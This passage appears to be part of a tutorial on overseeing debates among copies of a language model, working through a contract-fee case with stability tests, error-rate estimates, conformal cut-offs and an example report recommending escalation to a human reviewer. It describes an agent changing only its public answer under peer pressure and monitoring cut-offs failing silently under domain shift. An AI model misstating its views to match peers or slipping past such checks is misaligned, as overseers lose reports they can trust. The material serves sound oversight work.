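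The other two tests help explain the individual agents' answers. Agent 4 moved to "no fee" without any peers, so it may have reconsidered or may be unstable. Agent 5 kept "fee" when it was alone and still gives it in private, so it probably changed only its public answer. Each test ran once, so chance could explain any of these results. Still, the agreement fails two of the requirements for a stable consensus, and the overseer should not count it as five votes.

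The overseer now reads the reasons. Agents 1 to 4 cite a clause that lets customers leave without a fee after a price rise. In private, Agent 5 cites the next sentence, which limits that right to 30 days after the company announces the rise. The customer waited 34 days. Nobody mentioned this limit in the last round of the debate.

At the prices above, the case needs a review. If the overseer uses the 23.9% rate of wrong consensus among disputed exam questions as a rough first estimate of the chance of error, acting would cost about 120 on average, compared with 20 for a review. The test results and the missed deadline make an error even more likely.

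To justify acting, better results would have to lower the risk of error from 23.9% to 4%, which means cutting the odds of error from 0.314 to 0.042. Such results would have to be about 7.5 times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. Extra rounds provide much weaker evidence. In the earlier example where 96 of 100 agreements lasted, all 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones did, so right agreements were only 1.25 times as likely to last as wrong ones.

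If an overseer would escalate the case regardless of the test results, they could have skipped the tests and sent it to a person after round 0. The tests are worth running if clean results could change the decision, or if they save the reviewer time. Here, they save time because the reviewer can see from Agent 5's private answer which sentence to read.

The overseer would need roughly 75 similar cases with clean results and no errors to be reasonably confident that the error rate among such cases is below 4%. If the true rate were 4%, 75 cases in a row would contain no error only about 5% of the time.

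### What to report to the overseer

A report that says only "no fee, 5 to 0" leaves out almost everything that matters in this case. A short version could read:

> The agents favored "no fee" by 3 to 2 before discussion and by 5 to 0 after two rounds. All five are copies of one model, and Agent 5 still answers "fee" in private. When we restarted the discussion with "fee" ahead, it ended 5 to 0 for "fee". It is still unclear whether the 30-day limit applies to a customer who cancelled on day 34. We estimate the chance of error to be at least 24%, based on exam questions rather than contracts. We ran each test once and tried no other model. We recommend escalating the decision.

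This version keeps the losing argument and gives the source of the risk estimate. The full record should also contain the prompts, the model versions, every round's answers and any replies that software could not read. Shu had to drop 277 of 600 programs after round 1 because at least one model's reply was unreadable. In round 0, the models had split 4 to 3 on 31.1% of the dropped programs, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One model caused most of the failures, but a system that discards unreadable replies without recording them could still lose many of its most doubtful cases.

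### When the estimates stop being valid

A cut-off set for one kind of task may be useless for another. In *From Debate to Decision*, the cut-off for mathematics was almost 90 times as high as the one for law. An overseer who used the mathematics cut-off on law questions would discard every answer with less than 26% support, including many correct ones.

An overseer can sometimes notice the mismatch without knowing any right answers. When *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) moved cut-offs between two collections of network traffic, no answer passed in 96% to 100% of cases. But if the agents are confidently wrong on the new task, one answer may pass every time and nothing will look unusual. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts the cut-off using questions from the new domain, without their answers.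 This brought coverage closer to the target, but the method needs enough new questions to measure how they differ from the old ones.

Changing the agents can also invalidate an estimate, because the conformal guarantee depends on the debate procedure staying the same. A new model version or a reworded prompt therefore requires recalibration. Even a change that seems to affect only tone can matter. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that initially disagreed reached a wrong consensus in 11.2% or 32.0% of cases, depending on how the prompt described their relationships. The calibration debates also have to resemble real ones. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set cut-offs for 90% coverage using models that answered alone, and coverage fell to 74% when the models saw their peers unanimously give a wrong answer.

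The decision is hardest when the overseer has no known answers. They can still test whether an agreement is stable, but they can't set a conformal cut-off or estimate how often stable agreements are wrong. To get some answers, they can send reviewers a random sample of accepted cases along with the flagged ones. At 20 per review, 75 cases cost 1,500, as much as three uncaught errors. This doesn't help with questions that have no right answer, such as whether a workplace rule is fair. Those have no error rate to estimate, so the overseer can't use the 4% limit to decide when to escalate them.
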